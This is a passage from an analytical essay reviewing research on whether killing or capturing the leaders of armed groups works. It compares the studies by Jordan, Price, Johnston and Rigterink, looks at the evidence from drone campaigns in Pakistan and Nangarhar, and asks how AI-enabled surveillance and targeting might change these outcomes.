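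Good police work could also explain Price's result, since a state that is good at catching leaders is probably good at catching everyone else. Price used national income per person as a rough measure of a state's ability to fight terrorism, and called it imperfect. He then looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, deaths that don't depend on police work. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as other groups. This is the best evidence in the article that leaders themselves matter, but it comes from very few deaths and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. None of these groups ended in the year its leader died.

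### Johnston: comparing hits with misses

To account for the timing of attacks, Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones, as the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had done for assassinations of national leaders. If luck decides which attempts succeed, the failed ones show roughly what would have happened if the successful ones had failed.

Some of the failed attempts described in Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* do look like pure luck. American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill. Russian agents reportedly hid explosives under the seats of a car meant for the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his schedule changed and he rode with another driver. Zarqawi escaped by leaping from a moving truck.

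Johnston searched news reports for attempts on the top leaders of insurgencies. He kept only those in which someone attacked, raided or planted a bomb, and dropped rumoured plots and operations that the leader escaped before they began. Of the 118 remaining attempts in the 90 campaigns he studied, 46 removed the leader.

He then grouped the attempts by campaign and year, because several can fall in the same year of the same war. The main comparison covers 103 of these campaign-years. In 45 of them, a leader was dead or in custody by the end of the year, and in the other 58 every attempt failed. Before comparing results, he checked whether the two groups had been similar the year before. They were similar in democracy, wealth, army size, terrain elevation and the distance from the capital to the fighting. Countries in the successful group had somewhat larger populations, though that difference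 could be due to chance.

He found that the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government 32 points more likely to win, in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The margins of error are wide because there were so few cases. The true figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 43 points for ending the war and 18 to 46 for winning it. Even the low ends are large compared with an average year, when a campaign had about a 9 percent chance of ending and the government a 5 percent chance of winning.

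Johnston also found fewer deaths and fewer insurgent attacks after a successful attempt, but these results are less reliable. They aren't statistically significant in his simplest comparison, but become so once he controls for the region and the method of attack. The estimated fall in attacks then ranges from about half to four-fifths, depending on whether he also controls for the previous year's attacks.

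### Could the misses have done the damage?

A gap between hits and misses can open from either side. Removing a leader may help the government, but a failed strike may also hurt it, for instance by killing bystanders and driving their relatives to join the insurgents. If H is the chance that the war ends after a hit, M the chance after a miss and N the chance with no attempt at all, then

H − M = (H − N) + (N − M).

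The 27 points are the sum of what a government gains by removing the leader and what it loses by trying and failing. In principle, all 27 points could come from the loss caused by failed attempts, in which case the best policy would be not to try.

This is unlikely because few wars end in a given year without an attempt on a leader. If the chance of that is about 9 percent, a failed strike can lower it by at most 9 points, so successful strikes must account for at least 18 of the 27 points. But this assumes that the campaigns in which governments targeted leaders were otherwise typical, and they may not have been.

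Johnston addresses that doubt with a matching test. For each of 932 campaign-years, he estimated how likely the government was to target a leader, given the country's income and other measured characteristics. He grouped the years into four bands by that likelihood, then compared years with successful attempts, failed attempts and no attempts within each band. Compared with no attempt, a successful attempt raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points and of the government winning by 29. A failed attempt lowered those chances by 3 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

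The successes seem to account for nearly all of the gap. One of Jordan's objections is that Johnston should have looked at groups whose leaders nobody had removed. The matching test partly answers this, because it includes hundreds of years in which nobody tried to remove a leader. But matching can only adjust for factors the researcher has measured. Jordan also says that failed strikes can do harm that can't be measured by whether the war ended that year, such as giving the group practice in protecting its leaders.

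A bigger weakness of both the main comparison and the matching test is that none of the characteristics Johnston checked measures whether the government was already winning. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, but also on who controls the ground. Raids and sweeps, which need troops on the spot, removed the leader 64 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for bombs. Johnston also looked at whether the war ended in the same year as the attempt, so a leader's death in the final offensive counts as a successful attempt that ended the war.

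The effect of killing a leader is hard to separate from the effect of the military gains that made the killing possible. Soldiers killed Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola, in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire that April. His death surely helped to end the war, but the army could hunt him down because it had already driven his forces from their strongholds. Johnston's estimates adjust for the method of attack, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

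### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the three researchers measured different things.

| Study | Cases | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, early data | 298 arrests and killings, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | Collapse | 53 percent, against 70 percent |
| Price | 204 arrests and killings of top leaders, 1970–2008 | Groups with their leader still in place | Yearly risk of ending | 3.6 to 6.7 times higher |
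| Johnston | 118 attempts on top leaders, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | War ends that year | 27 points more likely |
| Jordan, 2019 book | 1,276 arrests and killings, 1970–2016 | Groups that did not lose a leader | Survival and activity | No significant effect on survival |

The choice of groups alone may be enough to reverse the answer. Before any modelling, about 70 percent of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 58 percent of those that hadn't. In Jordan's data, the figures were 53 percent for groups that lost a leader and 70 percent for those that hadn't. Price excluded minor groups, which tend to disappear before anyone targets their leaders, and this probably explains part of the reversal.

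The results also depend on which leaders a study counts. Jordan includes upper-ranking members as well as the top leader, while Price and Johnston count only top leaders. Jordan found that losing the top leader does more damage, so her broader data should show a smaller average effect. She thinks counting only top leaders biases Johnston's results towards success, but it could equally be the right choice if the question is what happens when the top leader dies.

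Johnston studied insurgencies, while Jordan and Price studied groups that use terrorism. The two categories overlap, but Jordan noted in her review that dropping the requirement that a group attack civilians would produce a different set of cases. Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* introduces a 2021 roundtable on Jordan's book, in which Megan Stewart argues that a large group with a bureaucracy and public services is an insurgency. On her reading, Jordan has shown that insurgencies withstand the loss of leaders better than small terrorist cells do. If so, Johnston's finding of such large effects among insurgencies is surprising, and the choice to study terrorists or insurgents can't explain why his results differ from Jordan's.

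The findings on age are easier to reconcile. Jordan and Price both found that losing a leader does little to a group more than about twenty years old. Johnston found the reverse, with a gain of 28 points in campaigns of up to ten years and 46 points in longer ones. But he had only 27 cases in the longer category, which grouped eleven-year-old wars with thirty-year-old ones. Jordan suspects that the result would have changed if Johnston had divided the older campaigns more finely.

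Studies disagree about religious groups. Jordan considers them among the hardest to destroy by removing leaders. Price also found them durable as long as their leaders were in place, but once they lost a leader they were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end. He thinks this is because followers rely on the leader to interpret the faith. But his estimate rests on few cases. Sixteen of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader had ended, compared with three of the 17 that had not lost one, so different outcomes for a couple of groups would have changed the ratio a good deal. Johnston found no clear difference for Islamist insurgencies, but his data included only ten removals of Islamist leaders and excluded the years after the September 11 attacks.

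Researchers disagree even about the same events. Johnston writes that Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled the Shining Path's bid for power. Jordan argues that the group withstood his arrest because it still had public support and a working organisation, and became fragile only later in the decade, before the police caught his successor, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999. Both accounts can be true, because a group can lose its chance of taking over a country and still have enough people to go on planting bombs.

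The data on attacks are poor for some of the most important groups. Jordan used the Global Terrorism Database, a standard catalogue of attacks based on news reports. Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State, pointed out in Tankel's roundtable that it recorded five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. His own archive contains 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, over 90 percent of which claimed at least one attack. Johnston also used the database, which is another reason to trust his results on how wars ended more than his results on violence. Price avoided counting attacks partly because 36 percent of those in the database have no named culprit.

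Whiteside nevertheless agrees with Jordan that removing leaders often achieves little, and he thinks Zarqawi's death is the clearest example of a strike that backfired. The strike rid the group of a controversial foreigner, and in the following months a loose front of allied factions became the Islamic State of Iraq, led by an obscure Iraqi bureaucrat and with formal rules for choosing the next leader. Those rules worked when American forces killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019. The group replaced him with a man whose real name it kept secret, and none of its foreign branches broke away.

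Most of the events in Jordan's data involved just nine groups, many of them Islamist or separatist. Stewart suggests that these groups may have become unusually resilient because governments kept killing their leaders, which gave them reason to guard the survivors and plan for succession. If so, the first few strikes against a group might do more damage than later ones, and a study that averages them together would miss the difference.

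The evidence favours a modest version of Price's and Johnston's view. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts on leaders accounts for the timing of attacks better than Jordan's work does, and Price's model corrects the bias in Jordan's early figures. Price's and Johnston's estimates are probably too high, because neither could measure well how close a group already was to defeat. Jordan is more convincing on the limits of removing leaders, since a large, old group with a bureaucracy and popular support will usually replace its leader and keep fighting. None of the three expects a single death to end such a group, and Johnston says that removing leaders works best as part of a wider campaign.

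### Killing or capturing

An AI-guided air strike can kill a leader but can't capture him, so any forecast should account for differences between the effects of killing and capture. Johnston found that killing a leader raised the chance of a war ending by 38 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by about 3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Price found no reliable difference between the two. Which one came out slightly ahead depended on how he set up the model, and the gaps were always small enough to be due to chance.

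Jordan's early results depended on the leader's rank. Her findings for top leaders agreed with Johnston's, but she found that arresting second-tier leaders did more damage than killing them (Wilson Quarterly, 2010), possibly because prisoners talk or because an arrest leaves no martyr to rally around. This difference could matter a great deal if cheaper searches lead governments to target people of lower rank.

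Part of the gap Johnston found between killing and capturing leaders may also come from how leaders die. Governments often kill insurgent leaders in battle, as Angola did with Savimbi, and a battle is more likely to reach the leader when the war is nearly over. Johnston classed only 25 attempts as non-lethal, compared with 94 as lethal, so the estimate for capture rests on few cases. Killing a top leader is probably at least as effective as capturing him for ending a group, but any advantage is probably smaller than the estimates of 38 points for killing and 3 for capture suggest.

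None of these measures includes what an attacker can learn from a prisoner. The Americans found Zarqawi because they learned his adviser's address in an interrogation. The commandos who shot bin Laden could still collect intelligence, in the form of his computers and files, because they were in his house. A drone strike leaves nobody to question and, unless troops reach the site, nothing to search. Watching a leader can also be worth more than killing him. Colin Clarke, another of the reviewers in Tankel's roundtable, notes that a government that kills a leader it has been monitoring loses a view of how his group works.

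A captured leader can also negotiate, and several on Johnston's list later did. Indonesia caught Xanana Gusmão, the leader of the East Timorese resistance, in 1992, and ten years later he became the first president of independent East Timor. Foday Sankoh, whose rebels terrorised Sierra Leone, was under arrest by 1997 and signed a peace agreement in 1999, though the fighting soon resumed. Turkey has held Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), since 1999. The PKK went back to war in 2004, but in February 2025 Öcalan called on it from prison to disband, and in May it announced that it would.

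These cases show that killing a leader may remove the only person with enough authority to hold the group together and persuade it to stop fighting. His successors may be too weak or too divided to make an agreement that their followers will obey, and a government that relies on strikes alone has to hope that it can win without one. The cases don't prove that capture leads to peace, however, and two of the three involved years of further fighting.

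### Does one death deter other groups?

The three main studies examine what happens to the group that lost its leader. A killing might also frighten other groups, in which case these studies would understate its value. Johnston suggests that a successful attack shows potential recruits and future leaders how much the government knows, which may discourage them.

Yasutaka Tominaga's 2016 doctoral dissertation tested whether killing or capturing an armed group's leader also affects similar groups. It used a spatial model, a statistical method for measuring how an event in one place affects its neighbours. A version appeared in a leading journal as *Killing Two Birds with One Stone?* (Tominaga, 2018). Jordan describes its findings as uncertain overall, with a deterrent effect in some cases. This evidence is too limited to support a forecast, but it is a reason to consider how a strike affects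 other groups as well as its target.

Stewart points out that armed groups copy practices that seem to work elsewhere, including ways to protect and replace leaders. Any other group could imitate the Islamic State's rules of succession, for example. A government that kills many leaders may therefore deter some groups but teach others how to survive, and no study has yet measured which effect is larger.

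## What did the drone campaigns show about sustained killing?

The American drone campaign in north-western Pakistan is the closest precedent for what AI may make possible, because it combined constant surveillance with quick strikes. Jordan, Price and Johnston treated each attack on a leader as a separate event. In Pakistan, the CIA watched the same districts for years and carried out more than 400 strikes, killing ordinary fighters as well as leaders. Violence fell in the areas where the drones operated, partly because militants feared being found. But when a strike killed a group's leader, that group seems to have attacked more over the next few months, mostly in other countries.

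Almost all the strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region about the size of New Jersey on the Afghan border. The main targets were al-Qaeda, whose leaders had fled there from Afghanistan; the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of about 40 militant leaders who wanted to overthrow Pakistan's government; and the Haqqani network, which operated on both sides of the border. The United States relied on drones in the tribal areas because it had no open military presence there, whereas in Iraq and Afghanistan it could send commandos on hundreds of raids.

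### Fewer attacks in the week of a strike

Militant attacks in the tribal areas began to climb in 2007, but drone strikes became frequent only in late 2008, so the violence may have led the United States to send more drones. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Johnston and Sarbahi dealt with this problem by comparing one week with another, arguing that the exact week of a strike depends heavily on chance. Clouds hide targets, other wars draw drones away, some drones carry no missiles, and the officials who must approve a strike keep their own schedules. The data covered all seven agencies of the tribal areas from January 2007 to September 2011. The model controlled for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected the whole region in a given week, such as a religious festival.

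On average, an agency suffered 0.88 terrorist attacks a week. In weeks when a drone struck it, the average was 0.68, nearly a quarter lower. Attacks in those weeks also killed and wounded fewer people, and militants attacked fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of helping the government. Violence in neighbouring areas fell slightly too, so the militants don't seem to have simply moved their attacks elsewhere in the region.

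Johnston and Sarbahi could not show that any of this lasted beyond the week of the strike. A group that has just lost several men may postpone an attack for a fortnight. Weather could also explain some of the quiet weeks. In a 2010 letter, Osama bin Laden advised his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. If militants stayed indoors when the weather let drones find targets, some weeks with strikes would have been quiet anyway. The model controls for weather that covered the whole region, but not for clear skies over a single agency.

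### Areas with and without drones

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) studied the programme as a whole in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*. They used details of US-Pakistani counterterrorism cooperation to work out where American drones were allowed to fly, then compared violence over time in those parts of the tribal areas with violence in the parts closed to drones. This let them attribute to the programme only changes that the closed areas did not share.

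The programme was associated with about 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the area it covered. In the year before it began, the area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month, so attacks fell by roughly half and casualties by at least half.

This effect is much larger than the one the weekly comparison showed, probably because that comparison missed most of it. If militants are always afraid of drones, they will be cautious even in weeks without a strike, so comparing those weeks with strike weeks measures only the added effect of the latest strike.

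Mir and Moore found that the damage done by the strikes could not fully explain the decline in violence. They concluded that much of the decline came from militants' efforts to avoid becoming targets, which made it hard for them to move, communicate and trust each other.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the drones, because Pakistani intelligence was helping the CIA and the Pakistani army was carrying out its own ground operations. If Pakistan did more against militants in the areas it opened to drones than elsewhere, its efforts caused some of the fall in violence. Even so, a drop of this size over a long period is the strongest evidence that a sustained campaign can reduce violence where it takes place.

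### Legibility and speed

Drones had flown over the tribal areas since 2004 but achieved little in the first few years. In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), Mir attributes their later effectiveness to two conditions that the United States met only from 2008.

He calls the first condition legibility, meaning detailed knowledge of the civilian population among whom an armed group hides. On the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2020), he explained that this knowledge comes a step before intelligence. Analysts use it to tell militants from everyone else and generate leads. For example, an analyst who knows the normal traffic on a valley road can notice a convoy that doesn't belong there. The knowledge comes from population data that a local government shares, large-scale interception of communications, and drone surveillance of a district's daily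 routines.

The second condition is the speed to act on a lead before the target moves. This requires a bureaucracy that can process intelligence quickly, commanders with the authority to approve a strike without referring every case to their superiors, and armed drones nearby.

From 2004 to 2007 the United States lacked the surveillance equipment and Pakistani help it later had, and al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban built bases, recruited widely and made local alliances. In 2008 the United States sent a large fleet of drones and other surveillance equipment, and the CIA obtained extensive secret help from Pakistani intelligence, even though the two governments were at odds over Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2014, both groups lost bases and fighters, and their alliances began to break up.

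Mir contrasts Pakistan with Yemen in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*. Until 2013, the United States did not keep up surveillance of the areas it targeted in Yemen, the Yemeni state could offer little help, and the rules for approving strikes were strict. American forces struggled to learn about the population or to act on the leads they had.

The Pakistani case alone cannot show how much each condition mattered, because surveillance improved, decisions became faster and killing increased sharply in the same few years. The number of strikes rose from five in 2007 to 122 in 2010. Mir's interviews are more useful here because they describe how militants reacted.

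### What fear of the drones did

Leaders in the tribal areas gave up their communication devices, stopped going to meetings and lost contact with their men for months. Ordinary movement became dangerous. Leaders and fighters began to suspect each other of spying for the drone programme, which helped to split the groups. They also suspected new recruits, so both organisations had trouble absorbing the few who came. Surviving mid-level members told Mir about desertions and shortages of men. He found no sign that anger over civilian deaths had brought in many recruits, though he stresses that local people were deeply aggrieved.

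Killing one member of a group can change the behaviour of all the others who fear they might be next. Suppose a group of 1,000 men loses 50 in a year (invented figures). The group shrinks by 5 percent, but if the other 950 stop using phones and gathering in groups, its ability to plan an attack may fall by much more.

In Pakistan, much of the damage from drone strikes came from the ways militants adapted to them, though critics of targeted killing often treat adaptation as the reason it will stop working. A commander without a phone was harder to find but also less effective. Adaptation should remain damaging if AI makes it easier to find people from small traces, because each phone call and meeting would then be riskier.

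However, the fear probably depends on the killing. Few people would go into hiding from drones that never fired, and Mir considers the deaths, which he describes as enormous in scale, an important part of the explanation. Nobody has found a place where militants faced the same surveillance without the strikes, so the effects of surveillance and strikes can't be fully separated. Some of Mir's evidence also comes from members of the groups the drones weakened, who may find it easier to blame an unbeatable weapon than their own mistakes.

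### More attacks after a leader's death

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) looked specifically at strikes on leaders and found a less encouraging result. Like Johnston, Rigterink compared successful strikes with failed ones.

Rigterink first had to decide who counted as a leader. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, had collected reports of 443 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, 137 of which reportedly targeted a named leader. American officials have a reason to exaggerate the importance of the people they kill, so Rigterink checked the names against profiles of militant groups that Stanford University had compiled independently. Only 45 of the 137 strikes involved a recognised leader. Fifteen of these killed the leader. In the other 30, the leader had typically already left, had not yet arrived, or was only wounded.

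In the second month after a strike, groups that lost a leader carried out 47.7 percent more attacks than groups whose leader had escaped. The difference was 70.3 percent in the third month and 52.5 percent in the sixth. Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss, so the increase was roughly three to five attacks in each of those months. The estimates for the other months were also positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. She found no effect beyond the seventh month.

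The misses do not seem to explain the gap, because attacks stayed at about their usual level after them. When Rigterink followed the groups for fifteen months, attacks were still 17 percent higher on average after a hit, so the groups had not simply brought forward attacks they were planning anyway.

Johnston's earlier study of insurgent leaders instead found some evidence of fewer attacks after a success, although those were its least reliable results. Rigterink's sample is even smaller, and it covers only groups that the CIA was already attacking.

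### Lost control or revenge?

Rigterink thinks the new leaders could not control their men. This is a principal-agent problem, in which a leader struggles to make subordinates with different aims do what he wants. A leader controls fighters by giving orders and punishing those who disobey, and both expose him to surveillance. A successor is likely to be worse at controlling fighters than the man he replaces, at least at first. He has also just seen his predecessor killed after revealing too much, so he has a reason to stay quiet.

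Weaker control leads to more violence only if fighters want more of it than their leaders do, and there is reason to think they often do. Experienced leaders know that killing civilians reduces public support for their group, while a young fighter may gain loot or promotion from an attack. In letters that American forces captured, al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told their branches to kill fewer Muslim civilians, but al-Qaeda in Iraq ignored such orders.

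The death of Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban until a drone killed him in November 2013, fits this account. He was reportedly ready to join peace talks. After his death the group split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks rose sharply.

To test her explanation, Rigterink looked for other signs of lost control. After a hit, groups carried out more attacks that they did not claim, as we would expect if leaders were disowning violence they had not ordered. Splinter groups were more likely to form between the third and fifth months. Fighting among militants increased in the third month, though her data included only 40 cases. The rise in attacks was also larger for al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the two organisations she classed as centrally controlled, but the Taliban figure depends on one hit and one miss.

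Her test on civilian targets almost repeats the main result, because the groups in her data averaged 5.07 attacks a month and 5.06 of these counted as attacks on civilian targets. Attacks on private targets, a much narrower category, also increased in some months and are better evidence.

Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau argued in 2017 that killing leaders makes groups more likely to attack civilians. They too compared hits with misses, and they described several occasions when Taliban leaders tried and failed to stop their men from attacking civilians indiscriminately. But their data source grouped several organisations under the name "Taliban", and Rigterink notes that they had to analyse all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one, with data ending in 2011. If drones were becoming more accurate while militants were attacking civilians more for other reasons, the hits would wrongly appear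 to have caused the change. Rigterink found that hits did become more common over time, and she adjusted for it. The two studies agree about the direction of the effect, but they cover many of the same strikes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Rigterink also tested other explanations for the rise. The number of victims per attack did not fall consistently, and attacks on military targets went up, which counts against the idea that weakened groups replaced a few large attacks with many small ones. Strikes that killed civilians were not followed by more violence, which suggests that civilian deaths did not cause the rise by bringing in recruits. She warns against relying on this last result because attack trends already differed before some of those strikes.

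Revenge is harder to rule out. A group that wants to avenge its leader, or to prove it can still fight, should attack difficult targets and claim responsibility. Attacks on military targets did rise, and claimed attacks rose in the month of the strike. But total attacks did not clearly increase until the second month, attacks that harmed Americans did not increase, and revenge does not explain why a group would hide its involvement or split. Lost control is probably part of the explanation, but revenge may be too.

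### Where the extra attacks happened

The increase came from attacks outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. In Pakistan, attacks did not clearly rise in any month after a hit, and they fell in the fourth month.

This pattern comes from the way Rigterink counted al-Qaeda's attacks. She included those by its branches in Yemen, Iraq, North Africa and elsewhere. The core group and its South Asian branch carried out only 44 of the 1,849 attacks she attributed to al-Qaeda. When she counted just those 44, the rise after a leader's death disappeared.

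She defends the broader count by arguing that al-Qaeda's leaders in the tribal areas at least tried to direct the branches, and that some branch leaders spent time there. That is reasonable, but much then depends on whether the deaths of a few al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan led to more attacks in countries such as Yemen and Iraq. Only six of the fifteen successful strikes were on al-Qaeda. The wars in those countries were also getting worse for other reasons. The result held when she allowed for separate trends in each region, which makes coincidence less likely, but it remains possible with so few deaths.

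### How both findings can be true

Mir and Moore compared places with and without a drone programme, while Rigterink compared strikes that killed a group's leader with strikes that missed, all while the programme was running. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group would carry out 20 attacks a month with no drones overhead, 10 with drones overhead and its leader alive, and 14 a month in the months after a drone killed its leader. Killing the leader would then raise attacks by 40 percent, but the group would still carry out fewer than it would without the programme. Rigterink acknowledges that her method cannot measure the effect of the drone threat, because the groups whose leaders escaped were living under the same threat.

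The two studies also counted attacks in different places. Mir and Moore measured violence in the tribal areas, so their figures would not include a bombing in Yemen. Most of the increase Rigterink found was outside those areas.

Their explanations are harder to reconcile. Mir thinks that forcing leaders into silence weakened the groups, while the principal-agent account implies that a leader's silence may lead to more violence. The effect may depend on whether the fighters are also under surveillance. Fighters in the tribal areas had to hide too, so they could do little with their freedom from supervision. Al-Qaeda's fighters in Yemen and Iraq could lose their supervision without being watched as constantly. Rigterink similarly suspects that a new leader finds distant fighters the hardest to control. Nobody has tested this combined explanation, but it accounts for both the fall in violence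 under the drones and the rise elsewhere.

### If AI extends surveillance, or only multiplies killings

If AI mainly lets governments watch more places more closely, the fall in violence in the tribal areas is the better guide. Linking phone records, camera footage and travel patterns is much of what Mir means by legibility, and software could do it where a government has too few analysts. Violence in the watched area might then fall without more strikes, as long as militants still believed a strike could come at any time.

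Software would not replace the local intelligence service that shared data with the Americans in Pakistan and helped them locate targets. A government without such a partner has to steal the data, as Israel did in Iran. The speed of strikes also depends on who may approve them and under what rules, such as the Obama-era requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. As militants give up their phones, the software has less data to analyze, so the attacker must rely more on drones and informers, which cost more.

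AI could instead make it easy to find leaders without watching their followers. An attacker might use hacked records to locate a commander, then kill him with a long-range missile without ever flying a drone over his men. The followers might then lose their leader without feeling the daily fear that kept fighters in the tribal areas from moving around. In that case Rigterink's result is more relevant, and governments should expect more attacks for several months after a leader's death, especially from distant branches. This forecast is less certain than the one for surveillance because it rests on fifteen deaths and on the decision to count al-Qaeda's branches.

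### Across the border in Nangarhar

The Afghan province of Nangarhar lies next to the tribal areas and had some of the same militant groups. *Drones, Afghanistan, and beyond* (Page and Williams, 2021) uses interviews that Afghan researchers carried out there in autumn 2015 with 37 men from two rural districts, most of them farmers or village chiefs. All had seen drones, 18 said drones had recently been overhead every day, and 25 had witnessed a strike or reached the site within about an hour.

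Their accounts partly support Mir. Thirteen said drones disrupted militants by frightening them. One man said the Pakistani Taliban had asked Afghan Taliban fighters to leave the area because a larger group would attract drones. Another said people should be thankful for drones because the local branch of the Islamic State feared nothing else.

But villagers were frightened too. Militants demanded food and shelter, and local custom made it hard to refuse. Families might die in a drone strike if they let the militants in, or be accused of spying, which was usually punished by death, if they turned them away. After strikes, militants interrogated local people, and one man said the Taliban had killed several villagers suspected of planting tracking chips in fighters' pockets. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks on tribal elders during weeks with drone strikes in Pakistan, but their measure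 would not include the killing of an ordinary villager accused of informing.

The greatest damage may have been to local government. Both districts belonged to tribes that governed themselves largely through councils of elders, called jirgas, and had often resisted outsiders, including militants. Some elders had moved away, and village chiefs said that drone activity had stopped them from holding or attending councils. People left weddings and funerals early because they feared that a drone operator would mistake the crowd for a militant gathering. Besides preventing militants from meeting, the drones disrupted gatherings of the people best placed to resist them. Elders and parents said that young men had become more open to extreme views since the strikes began, and that the community now had fewer chances to talk them out of those views.

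Page and Williams conclude that drones did more harm than good in these districts. Their interviews are good evidence of how surveillance changed village life, which statistics on attacks leave out. They are weaker evidence about the war, because the researchers did not measure whether attacks rose or fell and had no similar villages without drones to compare. The sample was small and not random, it included no women, and the militants caused much of the fear the men described. Even so, the interviews suggest that if a government eventually needs local people to keep the militants out, it gains less from drones than the fall in violence in Pakistan implies.

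### Eighteen countries with armed drones

*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, by Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, is the broadest test of whether Pakistan was an exception. They studied all eighteen countries that had armed drones, using data on terrorism from 2001 to 2019. One of their methods, a two-way fixed effects model, accounts for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. They found that countries experienced significantly less terrorism once they had an armed drone programme. Schwartz and Fuhrmann wrote in The Washington Post that armed drones "appear to be an effective counterterrorism tool" but that deciding when or whether to use them remained difficult, according to MIT News.

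This makes it less likely that the results from Pakistan depended entirely on local conditions, though it can't confirm Mir's explanation. A country that buys armed drones may improve its intelligence and its army at the same time. It may also buy them when terrorism is at its worst, when some decline would probably follow anyway.

Schwartz and colleagues also measured terrorism in the countries that owned the drones, which are often not the countries where the strikes happen. If killing an al-Qaeda leader in Pakistan led to more bombings in Yemen, those bombings would not be counted as an effect of the American programme.

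## What changes when many are killed quickly, or lower in the ranks?

Rapid killing can paralyse an armed group for weeks and leave it with worse commanders for years, but a group that keeps its recruits, money and outside support can usually rebuild. Killing ordinary members seems to achieve little unless very many are killed. The best recent test is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded. Israel killed much of its senior command in the autumn of 2024 and kept killing its members during the truce that followed, yet Hezbollah went to war again in March 2026. It is now far weaker than it was in 2024, but only partly because it lost its commanders.

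### Why the old averages may mislead

Johnston, Price and Jordan mostly studied people whom governments thought worth a long and costly search. Cheaper search adds lower-ranking targets, so the average killing should achieve less, even if the death of a top commander matters as much as ever. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deaths of a group's five most important members would each do it 10 points of damage, and the deaths of the next 95 would each do 0.1 points. A study of the first five would find an average of 10 points per killing. Applying that average to all 100 deaths would predict 1,000 points of damage, but the true total would be 59.5.

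Most of the Hezbollah members Israel killed in Lebanon after the ceasefire of 27 November 2024 were low-ranking. *Hezbollah*, an analysis by Israel's Alma Research Center, counts 254 members killed between the ceasefire and early 2026. It classes 187 as ordinary operatives, 58 as mid-level (up to the equivalent of a battalion commander) and only nine as senior. Alma thinks that killing ordinary operatives disrupts Hezbollah's routine but does not seriously slow its recovery.

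*The Leader of ISIS is Dead, but Are Targeted Killings Effective?* (Klein, 2022) reviews earlier research and reports that the quality of a group's attacks falls most after it loses mid-level leaders. This is plausible because bomb-makers, trainers and planners tend to be at that level. An attacker who could cheaply find and kill a hundred such specialists might harm a group more than one who killed a famous leader.

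The old averages could also be too low, because they mostly describe leaders lost one at a time. Enrique Dans of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that data, sensors and algorithms now make it possible to industrialise decapitation. A deputy who replaces a dead commander can ask colleagues what he doesn't know, but if the deputy and those colleagues die in the same fortnight as the commander, the next man may not know the plans or whom to call. None of the main statistical studies measured the loss of a whole tier of command.

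### The terror-stock model

In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) modeled the rate of suicide bombings as a function of the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Killings and arrests reduce this stock, but a killing may also draw in recruits who want revenge. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* uses a similar model, originally designed for pollutants that build up over time.

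In a simplified version, which leaves out the statistical detail, a group's membership changes each month by

R − (1 − b)K − A,

where R is the number of recruits who would have joined anyway, K the number of killings, b the number of extra recruits each killing draws in, and A the number of arrests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group gains 20 recruits a month and each killing draws in another half a recruit on average. Each killing then shrinks the group by a net half a member, so 40 killings a month would keep its size steady. With 15 killings a month, the group grows by 12 or 13 members a month, and the government might conclude that killing doesn't work. With 60, the group shrinks by 10 a month. A campaign that fails when finding targets is expensive could therefore succeed once AI makes finding them cheap.

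The result depends heavily on b, the number of recruits each killing draws in. If b is 0.9, holding the group steady takes 200 killings a month, and if it is one or more, no rate of killing will shrink the group. Arrests have an advantage if they provoke less anger. An arrest that draws in nobody shrinks the group by one, so in the example 20 arrests would have the same effect as 40 killings.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their model to three years of suicide bombings in Israel, which increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003. They estimated that killing suspected terrorists brought in enough recruits to raise the rate of bombings, which means that b was greater than one in the simplified version. Preventive arrests seemed more responsible for the decline. The researchers were surprised to find no association between the deaths of Palestinian civilians and recruitment.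 Klein cites other research that found more suicide bombings after Israeli strikes that killed bystanders than after strikes that killed only the target.

Three of the four researchers got a similar result in *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (2006), using a model in which each event's effect on the bombing rate fades with time. Arrests appeared to lower the rate, and more bombings followed targeted killings. But the data covered the same three years, so this checks the mathematics but doesn't show that the finding holds in other conflicts.

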